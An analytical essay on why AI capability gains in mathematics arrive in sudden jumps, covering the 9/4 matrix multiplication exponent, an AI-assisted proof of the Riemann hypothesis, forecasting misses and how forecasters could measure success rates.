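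Reinforcement learning can produce the same curve. Suppose a model uses the useful strategy once in a thousand attempts, and each round of training multiplies the odds of using it by 1.5. The model would use the strategy in only 8% of attempts after eleven rounds, but in 92% after twenty-three. With repeated sampling and no training, each attempt would keep its one-in-a-thousand chance, and the model would need about 2,300 attempts to have a 90% chance of using the strategy at least once.

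The example assumes that the model succeeds often enough in training for the strategy to be rewarded. If the model makes sixteen attempts at each problem, as in R1-Zero's training, the strategy at first appears in only 1.6% of these groups of attempts, and the model learns nothing from a group without a success. If a thousand training problems reward the same strategy, about sixteen groups contain a success in each round, and the model can quickly come to use the strategy often. If it helps on only one problem, this will probably never happen. An abrupt gain in training therefore requires many problems that share the same idea, much like an abrupt rise in a benchmark score.

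Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing itself. Small increases in its training time brought large improvements, followed by plateaus. This suggests that a jump in ability is more likely between two versions of a model than within one version's range of effort settings.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

In 2026 AI solved several problems that mathematicians had named as tests of deep originality, so it matters which kind of jump each result shows. Matrix multiplication has the clearest trend for comparison. The exponent $\omega$ is the smallest power for which two $n$ by $n$ matrices can be multiplied in about $n^\omega$ arithmetic operations. The school method takes $n^3$. Volker Strassen lowered the power to 2.81 in 1969, and Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reached about 2.3755 in 1990. According to *Multiplying matrices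 via polynomials* (2026), the record before this autumn was 2.371339, so more than thirty years of refining the same approach had lowered the exponent by about 0.004.

OpenAI's internal model then produced a bound below 2.258 in late September and a bound of 9/4 (2.25) on 2 October. The total improvement of 0.12 was a discontinuous jump, nearly thirty times as large as all earlier progress since 1990.

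The jump came with a change of representation. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, explain that the proof starts from the multiplication of polynomials and connects it to matrices through a theory Strassen published in the 1980s. Both ingredients were available to anyone in the field. The original proof showed that fast algorithms exist but did not construct one, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) soon supplied an explicit one. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* also proves that no combination of these ingredients can give a better bound than 9/4, so the new approach reached its limit almost at once. Extrapolating either the old trend or the new one would have misled a forecaster.

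On 24 November OpenAI released the other half, a proof that no algorithm can beat 9/4. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that the number of operations is at least a constant times $n^2$, which allows an exponent as low as 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the new argument as a long detour. If some algorithm did beat 9/4, one could use it to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. The networks would eventually become smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the algorithm cannot exist. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, and no trend in the upper bounds could have shown that they were wrong.

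### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that independent checkers accepted it within a day.

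The best account of how the idea arose is Alpöge's own letter, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians had long ago proved an analogous statement for function fields. One proof, due to Sergei Stepanov, depends on counting points with multiplicity, meaning how many times a function vanishes at a point. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, because finding one would be like differentiating a whole number.

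Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler "toy setting" and found the situation corresponding to it. Ideas from that setting led him and Claude to examine chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift playing the role of multiplicity. He writes that Claude then went far beyond him, and gives as an example the chain length Claude suggested, $\sqrt{X}$ for a sum over the primes up to $X$.

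This resembles the step from the fortress problem to the tumour problem, in which a solver applies the structure of one problem to another. Here a person chose the problem to borrow from, and Claude worked out much of the correspondence. The account is one participant's recollection, though it was written within days, while Poincaré wrote his thirty years later. It doesn't show how many other correspondences Claude tried.

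People who followed the problem closely could have seen some steps on the way. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a related result in the process. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* concluded that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week before. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced work on a determinant related to Stepanov's method. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that by the middle of the month AI had also proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. The timeline ends on 16 November with a generalised form of the full hypothesis.

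Fukui reports that five days after the release, a rewritten version proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, about 150 times fewer than the original. The length of the first proof was therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning the theorem needs. Alpöge did not disclose how much compute the first proof took, as Grey Enlightenment complains in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). Without that figure or any record of failed runs, outsiders can see that one problem went from unsolved to solved, but they can't place the proof on a curve of success against compute.

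Forecasters still did badly at predicting when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved. The forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was in the 2040s in July and 2035 just before the announcement. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about 2050, and that a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

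The superforecasters' miss is not serious, because events they give a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Claude itself did much worse, putting the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. If both forecasts had been about the same event, the proof would favour the panel's by 200 to 1. Within a week, prediction markets went from a 5% chance to over 50% that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, will be settled before 2028. Mowshowitz considers that an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low.

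### Spanning trees and problems by the hundred

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The question was whether an algorithm that uses no randomness can always find it in time proportional to the number of links, known as linear time. The papers that *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) cites trace the history from Otakar Borůvka's method of 1926 to Bernard Chazelle's of 2000, which missed linear time by a factor that grows so slowly that it never exceeds about four in practice.

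In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that closes the gap. According to Scott Aaronson's blog, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they verified, simplified and clarified them. The algorithm solved the open problem but hardly changed the running time. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran had already published an algorithm that is provably as fast, up to a constant factor, as any other that works by comparing costs, though nobody knew how fast that was. If the new algorithm also works by comparing costs, the old one has been running in linear time all along. A famous problem can therefore be solved without a jump in the quantity being studied.

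OpenAI's batches of results offer more information about compute and failures. In August the company published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that each solution cost less than $2,000 at the prices of an existing model, but that OpenAI did not say how many attempts at other problems had failed. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success.

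Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 results in the October batch from about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per result was about eleven times higher. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The three-hour average doesn't show how much computing any particular proof took, including the proof of the 9/4 bound.

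Hundreds of results published in one day may mean that a new generation of models broke the trend. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal frontier model. But if a company saves up results and publishes them together, the public record will show a sudden jump even if its models improved steadily. To tell which happened, somebody would have to give the previous model the same 4,000 problems and the same compute.

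### Whether small steps add up to insight

Before these results, some sceptics argued that a model that makes a little progress on a hard problem can't simply repeat the process until it solves it, because conceptual insight doesn't build up that way. They said a solver could make a thousand small advances within the usual way of seeing a problem and still see it the same way, just as trying a thousand domino placements doesn't change how someone sees the chessboard problem. They thought models did well on new problems only when a person had already done the hard part by laying the groundwork and asking the right question.

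Defenders of scaling replied that models would learn to lay the groundwork themselves because doing so would help them succeed. For example, a model trained on open problems in mathematics with an automatic proof checker would fail at nearly all of them until it learned to try simpler cases and related questions, and some of those answers would themselves be new. Sceptics answered that a model may be unable to acquire an ability even if it would be useful, just as evolution has not produced telepathy, though it would help animals in their social lives.

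The events of 2026 are strong evidence against the sceptics' main claim. Claude's failed attempt in August produced a new result, as the defenders had predicted, and a proof followed within months. In March, before either event, Tao had said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, which is a fair description of conceptual insight.

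Alpöge chose the direction, so the proof is compatible with the view that a person must supply the groundwork. The spanning-tree algorithm and the single-prompt results are much harder to reconcile with that view. It can still be defended for the choice of questions, since people had posed nearly all of these problems long before.

Commentators disagree about how far the success extends. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to work on anything that can be definitely tested, including the improvement of AI itself. Williams raises the possibility that they don't work far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so that a model could settle the hardest conjectures and still struggle to plan a wedding.

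The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved towards the faster view in November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, having earlier that year put superintelligence most of a decade or more away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI progressed so quickly in mathematics.

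The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, Erdil gave a median date of around 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself so fast that it surpasses every human expert before 2029.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with verifiable results and open-ended ones. They also think slow adaptation by people and organisations will limit how quickly AI has effects.

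The mathematics of restarts explains the difference between testable and open-ended tasks. With a proof checker, one success in a thousand attempts is enough, and that success can also serve as a training signal. Without a checker, the model has to recognise the right answer among 999 wrong ones, which models often failed to do on riddles and rebus puzzles. If Patel is right, checkable tasks will have to stand in for open-ended ones, or models will have to become much better judges of their own work. A forecaster who believes in the chasm should expect sudden gains mainly where somebody can build a checker.

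### What a forecaster could measure

A model's success with a hint may indicate what the next model will do without one. On the recent olympiad problems that Hasan and colleagues used, GPT-5.4 with a sketch of the strategy did almost exactly as well as GPT-5.5 without one. Testing GPT-5.4 only without sketches would have given no warning that the unaided score would double with the next version, but testing it with sketches would have shown that it could already carry out most of the proofs. This is one pair of models, and the close match is partly luck.

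Forecasters can't run the test on open problems, because it needs someone who knows the solution, but they can run it on problems that have just been solved. They could give the central idea of the 9/4 proof to models from before October and see which complete the argument. If several can, those models lacked only the idea, and other problems where only an idea is missing may be solved soon.

The spread of success rates near zero determines how much a model gains from extra attempts. The table compares three invented benchmarks on which a single attempt solves 20% of the problems.

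| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every problem | 20% | 89% | nearly 100% |
| Widely spread, under 1% on nearly a third of problems | 20% | 50% | 71% |
| Certain on a fifth of problems, zero on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A published score of 20% does not show how success rates vary from problem to problem. Measuring this variation takes the most attempts on problems that are rarely solved, which are the ones that matter most for forecasting. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success takes about 300 attempts on a problem with a 1% success rate, and about 3,000 if the rate is 0.1%.

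Small samples also need careful handling. Hasan and colleagues had 24 attempts at each problem. If $u$ of $m$ attempts succeeded, they estimated the chance that $K$ attempts contain a success by asking how often $K$ attempts drawn from those $m$ would include one:

$$1 - \binom{m-u}{K} \Big/ \binom{m}{K}$$

With two successes in 24 attempts, this method gives a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. Putting the observed rate of 2/24 into the ordinary formula gives 50%, and such estimates are too low on average. Neither method helps when there are no successes, because both then forecast a zero chance for any number of attempts. Pooling many problems gives a better answer, since the number of problems with one or two successes helps show how many of those with none have a small chance of success rather than no chance.

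A third source of sudden improvement is better software around an existing model, and gains from restarts are a sign that it could help. If ten fresh attempts beat one run of the same total length, the model is probably getting stuck on its own earlier text or stopping too early, and a developer can fix either without training a new model. Muse Spark 1.2 made much less use of a sketch after its own failed work, so a tool that removed that work might suddenly raise its scores. A forecaster who compared only long runs would mistake that rise for a new ability. If restarts don't help but a sketch helps a lot, the obstacle is more likely to be what the model learned in training, and the next jump will probably have to come from training.
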